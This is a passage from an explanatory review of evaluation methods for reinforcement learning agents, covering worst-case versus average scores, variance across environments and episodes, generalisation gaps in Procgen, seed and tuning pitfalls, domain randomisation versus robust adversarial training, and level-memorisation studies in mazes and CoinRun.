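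- The **worst-case score** is the minimum of S(x, θ) over all θ in Θ. It gives the level below which the agent never falls within the stated range.
- A **lower-tail score** is the average over the worst fraction of environments, such as the worst 10%. It describes how the agent copes when conditions are bad, without depending on a single extreme case.

The guide *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) suggests using worst-case performance when almost every episode must go tolerably well. In medicine, for instance, a treatment policy could have an excellent average while giving some patients very poor treatment.

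In this invented example, two agents face ten equally likely environments. Agent A scores 80 in each of the first eight and 20 in each of the last two. Agent B scores 78 in each of the first eight, 60 in the ninth and 10 in the tenth.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 68 | 69.4 | B | Which earns more in the long run? |
| Pairwise wins | 9 | 1 | A | Which is more likely to do better in a random environment? |
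| Worst case | 20 | 10 | A | Which has the higher minimum? |
| Worst fifth | 20 | 35 | B | Which does better in bad conditions? |
| Interquartile mean | 80 | 78 | A | Which does better in the middle half of its results? |

A sign test on nine wins out of ten gives a p-value of about 1%, so a tester could report that A is significantly better even though B has the higher average. Every row is correct, but a tester who chooses the measure after seeing the scores can pick one that favours either agent.

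The last row, the interquartile mean, is the measure Agarwal and colleagues recommend for summarising a few runs on many tasks. It discards the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest, which stops a few extreme scores from dominating. It is a poor choice for a robustness test because the worst quarter may contain the failures the test is meant to find. Patterson and colleagues saw rare catastrophic failures in almost every environment where they tried DQN, a deep Q-learning algorithm. In a moon-landing task, some agents flew away. They argue that discarding such runs only hides the algorithm's shortcomings, though they accept the interquartile mean for collections of games in which some are trivial and others nearly impossible.

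Worst-case scores are hard to estimate. The lowest score can only stay the same or fall as environments are added, so a minimum over 20 environments tends to look better than a minimum over 300. One unsolvable instance can also give every agent the same worst case. The average of the worst 5% of scores is steadier, but with 100 environments it uses only five scores. A single failure can also have a large effect on the ordinary average when the penalty is very large. In the 2009 helicopter event, the hybrid agent lost first place because of one crash.

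Testers can compare agents on a plot before choosing a single measure. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a curve that shows, for every score τ, the share of runs that exceed it. If one agent's curve is never below the other's, that agent does at least as well on the average, the minimum and every lower-tail score. In large benchmarks the curves often cross, and the tester then has to decide which part of the distribution matters most.

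### More environments or more episodes?

A tester with a budget of 1,000 episodes could run one in each of 1,000 environments, or 100 in each of ten. Let n be the number of environments, drawn independently from the generator, and m the number of episodes in each. The score of a fixed policy in episode j of environment i is

Yᵢⱼ = J + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Here J is the policy's true average score over the generator, bᵢ is how much easier or harder environment i is than average for this policy, and eᵢⱼ is the random variation from the individual episode. Let σ²_between be the variance of bᵢ and σ²_within the average variance of eᵢⱼ.

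Averaging the m episodes in one environment reduces the luck but leaves bᵢ untouched, because all m episodes share it. The variance of that environment's average is therefore σ²_between + σ²_within/m. Averaging over n independent environments divides this by n:

Var(mean) = σ²_between / n + σ²_within / (nm).

The number of episodes per environment, m, appears only in the second term. In an invented example, the standard deviation is 20 points between environments and 30 points between episodes in the same environment, so the variances are 400 and 900.

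| Environments (n) | Episodes in each (m) | Between term | Within term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.9 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 0.9 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Every row uses 1,000 episodes, but the standard error in the first row is almost 18 times that in the last. With ten environments, even a million episodes in each would leave a standard error of 6.3, because extra episodes only make the scores for those ten environments more precise. The tester needs at least 100 environments to bring the standard error down to 2, however many episodes each one gets.

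Liu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *On Performance Estimation in Automatic Algorithm Configuration*, give a more general formula that allows a different number of runs on each problem. They credit Birattari (2004) with showing that, for a fixed number of runs, variance is smallest when each run uses a new problem. They also prove that if only a fixed set of problems is available, the tester should spread the runs over them as evenly as possible. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, tested AI programming agents on rewritten code, with 20 rewritten versions of each task and one run per version.

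This rule assumes that new environments cost nothing. If setting up an environment takes as long as c episodes, minimising the variance for a fixed total time gives

m = √( c · σ²_within / σ²_between ).

With the variances above and c = 100, the best choice is 15 episodes per environment. That value of c might apply to a real robot, where moving the obstacles takes longer than driving around them.

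The rule is also useful only for estimating the average score. Campelo and Wanner (2020) object that Birattari's approach gives very little information about how an algorithm behaves on each problem. With one episode per environment, a tester can't tell a hard environment from an unlucky episode, so the lowest of 1,000 scores may reflect bad luck more than difficulty. To estimate worst-case or lower-tail scores over environments, a sensible plan is to run one episode in many environments, then rerun the lowest-scoring environments with fresh random seeds.

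### What does a generalisation gap measure?

Researchers often use the generalisation gap, the training score minus the score on unseen instances, to show how much an agent has memorised its training levels. The gap can mislead on its own, because an agent that has learned nothing has a gap of about zero. A policy that scores 90 in training and 70 on new levels has a gap of 20 but is far better than one that scores 30 on both.

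In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), Keshari argues that researchers should compare both the training and test scores with a random floor, the score of a policy that picks every action at random on the same levels. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels in each of eight Procgen games and tested them on 100 unseen levels. Each game had six training runs of 8 million steps, three for each of two network designs.

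Comparing scores with the floor, which is the score of random play, revealed a problem with how agents choose actions during the test. A PPO policy assigns a probability to each of Procgen's 15 actions. The tester can either sample an action from these probabilities or always take the most probable one, which is the greedy rule. In the game Miner, where the floor was 1.17, the same trained policies scored 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling but 0.60 with the greedy rule, which is worse than random play.

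No simple correction converts one result into the other. Sampling was also better in CoinRun and Heist, but the greedy rule was better in FruitBot (25.79 against 22.89). In StarPilot, the difference was within the noise.

The greedy scores may be low because an uncertain policy gives a useless action slightly more probability than any other. The greedy rule then repeats that action forever, whereas sampling eventually tries something else. Another possible explanation is that some actions have identical effects, so a move with the highest total probability can lose because that probability is split among several actions. Keshari tested the second explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. This never significantly improved on the ordinary greedy rule, which supports the first explanation but doesn't prove it.

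Equivalent actions also distort entropy, a common check on training. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. For 15 actions it runs from 0, when one action is certain, to ln 15 ≈ 2.71, when all are equally likely. In Miner, three of the actions all move left, so a policy that divides its probability equally among them has an entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, although it always does the same thing. A researcher who sees high entropy after training might therefore wrongly conclude that the agent hasn't learned.

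Choices between equivalent actions accounted for 32–66% of the entropy across the eight games. An entropy check, using cut-offs Keshari chose, flagged six games as doubtful. In four of these, the sampled policies scored clearly above the random floor. The result for BossFight was inconclusive, and only Heist had a score on unseen levels close to chance.

Heist is an example of how this affects a gap. The table gives average scores, including those from longer runs of 25 million steps, which also used more parallel copies of the game.

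| Heist policy | Training levels | Unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million steps, sampling | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| 8 million steps, greedy | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 25 million steps, sampling | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| 25 million steps, greedy | 3.55 | 0.92 | 2.62 |
| Random floor | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |

The greedy policy after 8 million steps plays worse than chance on both sets of levels, yet it ranks best of the four trained policies at generalising if judged by the gap alone. The longer training with sampling raised the training score well above the floor but did not measurably improve the score on unseen levels. Even random play has a gap of 0.39, though that is small enough to be noise.

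Keshari also examined the code behind twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested agents on unseen levels, and all eleven used sampling for agents of this type, but nine made no explicit choice in the code that ran the test. Their published results aren't necessarily wrong, and Keshari doesn't claim they are. Each project used the same procedure for training and test scores, so the comparison was at least consistent.

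The agents in this study were weak, trained briefly and without reward normalisation, so the difference between sampling and greedy scores may be smaller for well-trained policies that strongly prefer one action. The random floor is also easy to beat. On Procgen's own scale, where zero is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen, the Dodgeball policies scored slightly below zero, although they clearly beat random play. Even so, the floor takes only minutes to measure, and it prevents a small gap between two bad scores from being mistaken for good generalisation.

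### Seeds, tuning and uncertainty

The variance formula above applies to one fixed policy. Training the same algorithm from a different random start may produce a much better or worse policy, so a claim about the algorithm also needs several training runs. Patterson and colleagues say that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims and that even 30 may be too few when the results are very uneven. When they ran DQN on Puddle World, about 5% of runs failed badly. A tester who did ten runs would see none of these failures about 60% of the time, and would then report an average that was too high and an error margin that was too small.

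Jordan and colleagues tested how reliable such margins are. They ran eight algorithms on 14 small environments, with about 334,000 runs for each combination, and treated the results as the true values. They then checked how often intervals calculated from small samples of these runs contained the true values. They concluded that at least 100 runs per combination are needed, although the caption to their plot gives a threshold of 50 for equal weights. Many highly cited papers used between one and five. Adding environments reduced the uncertainty about which algorithm was best.

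Pairing the agents, by testing both on the same environments, makes better use of a limited budget. A hard environment lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference. With the earlier variance of 400 between environments and a correlation of 0.9 between the agents' scores, the environments contribute a variance of 80 to the difference, compared with 800 if each agent had its own draw. Pairing therefore reduces this part of the error as much as using ten times as many environments would.

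Tuning introduces a different error, because the settings with the highest estimated score are likely to have been lucky. If a designer tries 100 equally good settings and estimates each one's average score with a standard error of 5 points, the highest estimate will typically be about 12.5 points too high. Patterson and colleagues therefore advise testing the chosen settings again with new seeds, much as Whiteson and colleagues retested theirs in new environments. Retesting removes the exaggeration, but the designer may still have picked the wrong settings. Every algorithm should also get the same number of settings to try.

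Seeds must not be tuned like other settings. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce published results for Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm popular for simulated robots, and found more variation over 30 runs than the original paper had reported over five. Keeping only the best five of their 30 seeds brought their results closer to the published ones, though they don't know how the original runs were selected. They also found that DDPG, the older algorithm used for comparison, did much better after tuning than the original paper had suggested.

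An error margin has to match the claim it supports. A confidence interval for the average narrows towards zero width as the number of runs grows. A tolerance interval estimates the range that contains, say, 90% of individual runs, and it stays wide if the agent is unreliable. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals when the behaviour of each agent matters.

A tester using a generator also has to treat environments, not episodes, as the independent observations. In the example with ten environments and 100 episodes in each, treating all 1,000 episodes as independent would give a standard error of about 1.1, when the true figure is 6.4. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can understate it in the same way. The version that Agarwal and colleagues recommend resamples runs within each task and keeps the tasks fixed. That suits a fixed suite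 of games, but a claim about new environments from a generator requires resampling the environments as well.

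## How well do policies cope with changed physics?

A policy trained on one simulated body usually performs worse when the body's weight or the floor's friction changes. Training on a range of physical conditions helps less outside that range than within it. Packer and colleagues compared six algorithms in this way in 2018 and found that most of those designed to generalise did no better than ordinary ones.

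### Plain and specialised algorithms in 2018

Each of the six tasks had the three versions described earlier: deterministic (default values), random (ranges around the defaults) and extreme (values just outside those ranges). Besides the cart and pole, the tasks were:

- Mountain Car, which varied the push force and the car's mass
- Acrobot, which varied the length, mass and moment of inertia of the arm's two links
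- Pendulum, which varied length and mass
- HalfCheetah and Hopper, a two-legged and a one-legged robot, which varied motor power, torso density and joint friction.

The two plain algorithms were PPO and A2C, the latter of which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. Packer and colleagues combined each with two specialised schemes, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt is meant to produce a robust policy by training on the worst episodes. In this study it ran 100 episodes per round and trained on all of them for the first 100 rounds, then on only the ten with the lowest reward in each round. RL², the algorithm with a memory, is meant to produce a policy that adapts. Its network receives its own past actions and rewards, from which it could in principle infer the physics.

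Packer and colleagues trained each algorithm for 15,000 episodes on each version, then tested each trained agent for 1,000 episodes on every version, which gave nine combinations of training and test versions. They scored each agent by the percentage of test episodes in which it reached a goal, such as walking 20 metres. They preferred this to total reward because a heavier torso changes a robot's energy use, and therefore its reward, without changing what counts as success.

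Three numbers summarise the nine results. "Default" is the success rate when a policy is trained and tested on the deterministic version, and "interpolation" is the rate when it is trained and tested on the random version. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of three success rates: trained on deterministic and tested on random, trained on deterministic and tested on extreme, and trained on random and tested on extreme. Rates of 90, 60 and 40, for example, give the cube root of 90 × 60 × 40, which is 60. Two of the three rates come from policies trained only on the default values, so "extrapolation" understates how well varied training works outside the training range.

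| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

The scores are averages over the six tasks and five runs, and the first four rows show results for networks without memory. Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain algorithms generalised better overall. The exception was EPOpt with PPO, which beat plain PPO on all three measures and had the best interpolation score.

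| Task | PPO, interpolation | EPOpt with PPO, interpolation | PPO, extrapolation | EPOpt with PPO, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 100.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 | 73.6 |
| Mountain Car | 84.1 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 87.4 |
| Acrobot | 72.8 | 69.2 | 64.9 | 65.1 |
| Pendulum | 31.8 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 54.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 95.0 | 99.3 | 38.5 | 53.4 |
| Hopper | 39.7 | 80.8 | 10.4 | 21.4 |

Plain PPO failed in every Pendulum episode, even with the default values, so EPOpt's lead there reflects getting PPO to train at all more than it reflects generalisation. Without Pendulum, EPOpt's lead shrinks from 10.9 points to 2.1 in extrapolation and from 14.6 to 8.4 in interpolation. Nearly all of the remaining interpolation lead comes from Hopper.

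EPOpt with A2C mostly failed to learn even the default tasks, which may have little to do with robustness. Plain A2C updates every few steps, whereas EPOpt waits for 100 complete episodes, so 15,000 episodes allow only 150 rounds of learning. RL² had a different problem. PPO trained badly with any network that had a memory, but A2C did not. An ordinary memory network reached 72.2% in interpolation with A2C, compared with 46.3% for RL². The 2018 results are therefore good evidence that the specialised schemes were hard to train, but weaker evidence against the ideas behind them.

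Oddly, several algorithms did better on Mountain Car in extrapolation than in interpolation. Packer and colleagues plotted the reward for each combination of parameters and found that much of the extreme version consisted of cars with a strong push, which climb the hill easily. Parameter values outside the training range can therefore make a task easier.

Varied training also changed how the robots moved. HalfCheetah robots trained on the random and extreme versions leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps, which made them slower but apparently harder to knock over.

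### Noise, wind and a heavier body

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated changes in physics from noise. They varied body mass, friction, gravity and a constant horizontal wind for the walking robot Walker2d. The physics changed at every time step in some tests and only between trials in others. They also added random errors to the robot's sensors and actions.

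Policies trained on the default robot performed worse under all of these changes. They were more sensitive to errors in their observations than to the other kinds of noise, and more sensitive to body mass than to wind. Zhao and colleagues then trained PPO with each kind of variation at a strength of 0.2 and tested it at strengths of 0.2 and 0.4. The table gives the average reward of 12 trained policies, each tested in 20 episodes.

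| What varies in the test | Default training, test at 0.2 | Varied training, test at 0.2 | Default training, test at 0.4 | Varied training, test at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor errors | 2,522 | 3,036 | 938 | 1,304 |
| Action errors | 2,096 | 3,044 | 920 | 1,952 |
| Physics, at every step | 3,134 | 3,225 | 2,529 | 2,660 |
| Physics, between trials | 3,229 | 2,985 | 2,462 | 2,468 |

Varied training clearly helped against sensor and action errors, even when the errors were twice as large as in training. It gave no clear benefit when each trial had its own fixed physics, which is the kind of variation a generator usually produces. This may be because learning to walk with many different bodies takes longer, and the policies trained on varied physics had the same number of training steps as those trained on the default robot. The varied-physics policies scored 2,445 during training, compared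 with 3,129 for the default-robot policies.

Across all five tasks, including Walker2d, training with varied physics or noisy sensors tended to improve test scores, though it sometimes made learning fail. Smaller networks and a bonus for keeping actions random often helped too, but no method worked for every task and type of noise.

Zhao and colleagues also warn against choosing algorithms by their training scores. They compared seven variants of PPO and calculated the correlation between training reward and robustness for each combination of five tasks and four kinds of variation. Eighteen of the 20 correlations were negative, so variants with higher training scores tended to be less robust. But with only seven variants, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only three of the 20 were significant, and none of those involved fixed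 changes in physics. The results show that training scores are a poor guide to robustness, but they don't show that high training scores cause fragility.

### Training for the worst environment

Varied training, which roboticists call domain randomisation, looks for the policy π with the best average score over the generator's distribution:

max over π of E_{θ∼P} [ S(π, θ) ].

Robust reinforcement learning replaces the average with the minimum over a stated set of environments U, called the uncertainty set:

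max over π of [ min over θ in U of S(π, θ) ].

EPOpt lies between the two, because it improves the average of the worst tenth of episodes. The robust version needs no probabilities, but the designer must still decide what belongs in U. If U includes a floor with almost no friction, the policy with the best worst-case performance may move slowly on every floor.

Researchers usually treat the problem as a game between the agent and an adversary that makes the environment harder. In RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning), for instance, the adversary pushes the robot while it walks. The agent and the adversary take turns training, each against the latest version of the other.

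Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, let the adversary change the simulator's physical constants, but only within a limited distance of the default physics. They use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one set of predictions into another. Their version squares the distance moved, so if the default simulator predicts an exact position, an error of 1 centimetre every time counts the same as an error of 10 centimetres one time in a hundred. The limit can therefore allow frequent small errors or rare large ones, but not frequent large ones.

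Their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. It holds the policy fixed and searches within the limit for the physical constants that lower the score most. The simulator provides no formula for the direction of this search, so the algorithm estimates it by trying small random changes to the constants.
2. It holds those constants fixed and improves the policy with PPO.

Abdullah and colleagues first let the adversary represent the physics with a neural network, but this produced physically impossible behaviour, such as a pendulum whose angle changed while its angular velocity did not. Letting the adversary change only the simulator's constants prevents this.

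### What if the test varies something that training did not?

A designer rarely knows every property that will differ in use. To test how policies cope with this, Abdullah and colleagues let the adversary change only the floor's friction and the torso's density during training. They then created 1,000 test robots by varying all 11 physical parameters of Hopper, including joint damping and the density of each body part, and did the same with the 21 parameters of HalfCheetah.

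Most of the robust policy's average returns were around 3,000 for Hopper and 4,500 for HalfCheetah. Plain PPO's were mostly about 1,000 for Hopper and spread almost evenly over a wide range for HalfCheetah. The robust method's returns improved further when the adversary could change all the parameters during training. Robustness to two parameters therefore carried over only partly to the others.

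The experiment doesn't show that an adversary is better than random variation, because plain PPO had trained only on the default physics. A fairer comparison would have been with PPO trained on random values of the same two parameters. Abdullah and colleagues themselves complain that robust methods are too often compared only with algorithms that weren't trained for robustness. In simpler tests, their method did outperform two robust algorithms, but they couldn't compare it with EPOpt because there was no published code.

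An adversary is expected to be most useful when many parameters vary at once. Suppose a robot falls only when three particular parameters are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. Independent random sampling would produce this combination only about once in 1,000 draws. An adversary might find it sooner by changing the parameters in the direction that lowers the score. Whether it does depends on how smoothly the score changes with the parameters.

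### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) made the comparison with random variation. Its Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite contains six simulated control tasks, mostly with walking robots, and lists uncertainty sets with one, two or three physical parameters. For the two-legged walker, the largest set covers friction from 0.1 to 4.0 (default 0.7), torso mass from 0.1 to 5.0 (default 3.53) and thigh mass from 0.1 to 6.0 (default 3.93).

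The suite takes evenly spaced values from each parameter's range and tests every combination. Ten values for each of three parameters would give 1,000 environments. The suite tests every method on the same grid, which includes combinations of extreme values as well as moderate ones. The lowest score on the grid is only an estimate of the true worst case, because a harder environment may lie between grid points.

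The main experiment used five tasks with three varying parameters each. All the methods used TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and trained for five million steps with ten random seeds. Plain TD3 trained on the default physics, while domain randomisation drew the parameters uniformly from the uncertainty set. In M2TD3, an adversary chose the parameters from that set. In RARL and NR-MDP, the adversary interfered with the agent's actions instead.

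Zouitine and colleagues rescaled the scores so that plain TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

| Method | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, default physics only | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 did best in the worst case and domain randomisation did best on average, as expected from their objectives. Domain randomisation also beat RARL on both measures, so training against an adversary does not guarantee a more robust policy.

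The average-case result is more secure than the worst-case one. Domain randomisation beat M2TD3 in all five tasks, and in two of them the gap was much larger than the spread of the results. In the worst case, M2TD3 had a clear lead only with the four-legged Ant, where it scored 1.0 against 0.06 for domain randomisation. Domain randomisation was slightly ahead with HalfCheetah. In the humanoid stand-up task, M2TD3's score of 1.0 had a standard deviation of 3.32, so the comparison is almost meaningless.

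The default physics is also a weak baseline in at least one task, Hopper, where the default torso mass is 3.53 but the listed test range stops at 3.0. Plain TD3 therefore trained on a heavier torso than any in the test, while domain randomisation and M2TD3 trained within the test range.

Some robust methods may also prepare policies for environments that can't exist. Their adversary chooses new physics at every time step, whereas each robot in these tests keeps the same mass throughout. The two problems have the same solution if the adversary's choice in one state never restricts its choice in another. Real robots don't satisfy this condition, because a leg can't be heavy on the ground and light in the air. Zouitine and colleagues point out that the resulting policy may differ from the one that is best against fixed but unknown physics.

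### Do specialised methods now beat varied training?

Some specialised methods outperform plain training on varied environments under particular conditions, but none has a general advantage. The case for a specialised method is still strongest when the agent's owner cares about the worst environment in a stated set, as in the Ant result. Plain training remains hard to beat for average performance within the training range. Work from 2025 and 2026 adds evidence both for and against specialised methods.

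A promising method is RAPO, which Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, designed to avoid the faults of both approaches. They argue that domain randomisation wastes effort by treating every environment alike, while adversaries can make training unstable or policies too cautious. RAPO therefore trains on a collection of environments and gives more weight to those in which the current policy does badly. In simplified form, environment k gets a weight proportional to

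ρₖ · exp(−Jₖ / τ),

where ρₖ is its original weight, Jₖ is the policy's score there and τ controls how strongly RAPO favours bad environments. Suppose three environments start with equal weights and the policy scores 100, 80 and 20 in them. With τ = 40, their new weights are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. A very large τ would bring back equal weights, and a very small one would leave only the worst environment. A second part of RAPO applies a similar idea to the possible next states within an episode.

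Kim and Sreenath report that RAPO outperforms other robust methods and copes better with physics outside the training range. This is evidence of progress among specialised methods, but outperforming them doesn't show that RAPO beats plain domain randomisation, which had already beaten some of them in the 2024 suite.

A curriculum is another alternative to uniform sampling. It starts with easy environments and adds harder ones as the agent improves. *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (Ray, 2026) sets an upper limit for each parameter and trains on random values below it. The algorithm then estimates how raising each limit would change the policy's expected reward. It raises a limit when the estimate indicates that this would make the task harder. Training still includes easy environments, which should help the agent retain what it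 has learned.

Ray tested the method on a racing game with varying bends and obstacles, and on a two-legged walker with varying friction, pits and slopes. Ray trained agents with each method, using PPO for a million steps and five random seeds, then tested them on 500 environments sampled from the full ranges. The table gives mean rewards and standard deviations for some of the methods.

| Training method | Car racing | Two-legged walker |
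|---|---|---|
| Easiest environment only | 540 ± 178 | 90 ± 144 |
| Random values from the full ranges | 557 ± 174 | 111 ± 132 |
| Limits raised on a fixed schedule | 617 ± 166 | 117 ± 142 |
| ALP-GMM, an earlier automatic curriculum | 508 ± 148 | 116 ± 139 |
| Ray's curriculum, with a penalty on large shifts | 650 ± 134 | 112 ± 131 |
| Ray's curriculum, without the penalty | 448 ± 122 | 127 ± 136 |

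Ray's curriculum has the highest mean in both tasks, but with a different version in each. The version that did best with the walker did worse in the racing game than training on the easiest track alone, and the version that did best in the racing game did about as well as random sampling on the walker. Choosing the better version for each task is a form of tuning to the test results. Among the methods that were not versions of Ray's curriculum, a fixed schedule with no automatic adjustment had the highest mean in both tasks. In the racing game, it also led to fewer collisions than the version of Ray's curriculum that did best there (0.39 against 0.60).

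The differences on the walker are also small compared with the spread. Each method had only five training runs, which are too few to separate 127 from 111 if the standard deviations describe differences between runs. If they describe differences between test environments, they don't measure how much the result would change with new training runs.

Broader tests show that robust methods can still fail. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 60 tasks that can disturb an agent's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself. The disturbances may be random or adversarial, and the tester can apply them only in the test or during training too. OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, did much worse than in unchanging environments when gravity and wind varied for Ant and when the lengths of Hopper's torso and foot varied, even though it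 had trained with these changes. The experiment compared OMPO with its own results under stable conditions, so it doesn't show whether plain PPO would have coped better.

The range of physics used in training may matter as much as the choice of algorithm. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) trained three standard algorithms on 18 tasks with five levels of variation in the physics, from the default only to a very wide range. The algorithms were PPO, Soft Actor-Critic and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it. One set of tests used physics near the default, and another used physics further from it. The physics in the second set was outside the two narrowest training ranges and inside the two widest.

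All three algorithms could benefit from varied training, and none had a consistent advantage. The effect depended on the task, the algorithm, the width of the training range and the type of test. If researchers train a new method on a wider range than the methods they compare it with, they may therefore mistake the benefit of the wider range for an advantage of the algorithm.

Widening the range can also make a policy worse at tasks that need fast, accurate motion. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained on very different physics may move cautiously even on the default robot. It recommends measuring the real robot as accurately as practical and then varying only what remains uncertain, with realistic links between the parameters. The tester should then check the policy both on the default robot and on settings left out of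 training.

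## What have procedurally generated benchmarks shown?

An agent trained on a few hundred generated game levels can play them almost perfectly and still do badly on new levels from the same generator. Adding training levels narrows the gap, but agents in the main experiments often needed thousands of levels to close it, and tens of thousands in one maze game.

These benchmarks apply the zero-shot test to levels numbered by seed. For instance, an agent might train on levels 0 to 199 and be tested on others. A robot with a heavier torso may look just like the default one, but game levels usually look different from one another. A policy can therefore learn to recognise each training level and repeat the actions that worked there.

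### Equal training scores, unequal test scores

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues used a maze generator to study this kind of memorisation in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent moves around a grid, collecting objects that earn points and avoiding those that cost points. The maximum score in every maze is 2.1. The agents learned with A3C, a close relative of A2C, on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, while a separate process tested the latest policy on mazes outside the training set.

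The table shows the results for the simplest type of maze. A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every part of an image, while a fully connected network has separate weights for each position.

| Training mazes | Training reward, both networks | New mazes, convolutional | New mazes, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
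| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

All eight training scores are perfect, so they don't show which agents can handle a new maze. The convolutional network probably does better because an object in these mazes is worth the same wherever it lies. A network that has learned to recognise a valuable object in one corner can recognise it in the others.

Zhang and colleagues then flipped the sign of each object's value with probability one half in each training maze. They tied the flips to the level number, so the values stayed the same whenever a maze reappeared. An agent could therefore do well only by remembering individual mazes. With 1,000 of these mazes, the convolutional agents still earned a reward of 2.0 in training but scored −0.1 on ordinary new mazes. With 10,000 mazes, their training reward fell to 1.2, so their capacity to memorise was large but limited.

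Researchers who tested agents on Atari games had tried to catch memorisation by adding randomness. They had good reason to, because an algorithm called Brute, which searches for a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen, had once beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. One remedy, "sticky actions", sometimes makes the game repeat the agent's previous action. Another starts the agent from a random position.

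These remedies expose Brute, but Zhang and colleagues found that they barely affect a neural network that has memorised its levels. Agents still scored highly on their training mazes when the tester added sticky actions, random starts or both, and only their failure on new mazes revealed the memorisation. The network receives the screen as input, so it can get back on course after a small disturbance in a maze it was trained on.

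### How many levels are enough?

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI designed the game CoinRun for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The player starts at the far left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the player collects it, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. Later researchers moved the coin so that it was no longer always at the far right.

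To build a level, the generator first picks one of three difficulty settings at random. The setting affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. About 4.3 billion seeds are available.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Another agent got a new random level in every episode, about two million in total. The smaller network in the table has three convolutional layers and was common in Atari research. The larger one, IMPALA-CNN, is deeper. Each score is an average over five training runs and appears to be the percentage of levels completed.

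| Training levels | Smaller network, training | Smaller network, new levels | Larger network, training | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, the two networks performed equally well on new ones. The larger network outperformed the smaller one only when trained on more levels, and it needed about 4,000 for its score on new levels to come within two points of its training score. The smaller network was still improving at 16,000. The number of training levels needed therefore depends on the agent.

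The number of training levels an agent needs to generalise well also depends on the game. In a second game, RandomMazes, the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. An agent trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92.1% of them but only 68.1% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, the scores were 99.2% and 87.5%, whereas the larger network's gap in CoinRun had almost vanished with that many levels. The gap in RandomMazes shrank to about one percentage point only at 64,000 mazes. These agents needed a network with memory to explore the mazes efficiently, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that this kind of memory may generalise poorly.

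A third game, CoinRun-Platforms, has several coins and larger levels. Agents trained on more levels eventually did better even on the training levels, with an average score of 10.4 for 1,600 levels and 15.2 for about 410,000. In supervised learning, by contrast, a larger training set usually makes the training examples harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think the generator accidentally creates a curriculum, in which agents learn skills on easy levels and then use them on hard ones.

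### Does regularisation replace extra levels?

Regularisation is a general name for techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. They were standard in supervised learning but less common in deep reinforcement learning, where testing on the training levels left no gap to reduce. Cobbe and colleagues tried several of them on 500 CoinRun levels with the larger network:

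- **L2 regularisation** penalises large weights.
- **Dropout** switches off random parts of the network during training.
- **Data augmentation** covers random rectangles of the image with random colours.
- **Batch normalisation** rescales the signals inside the network.

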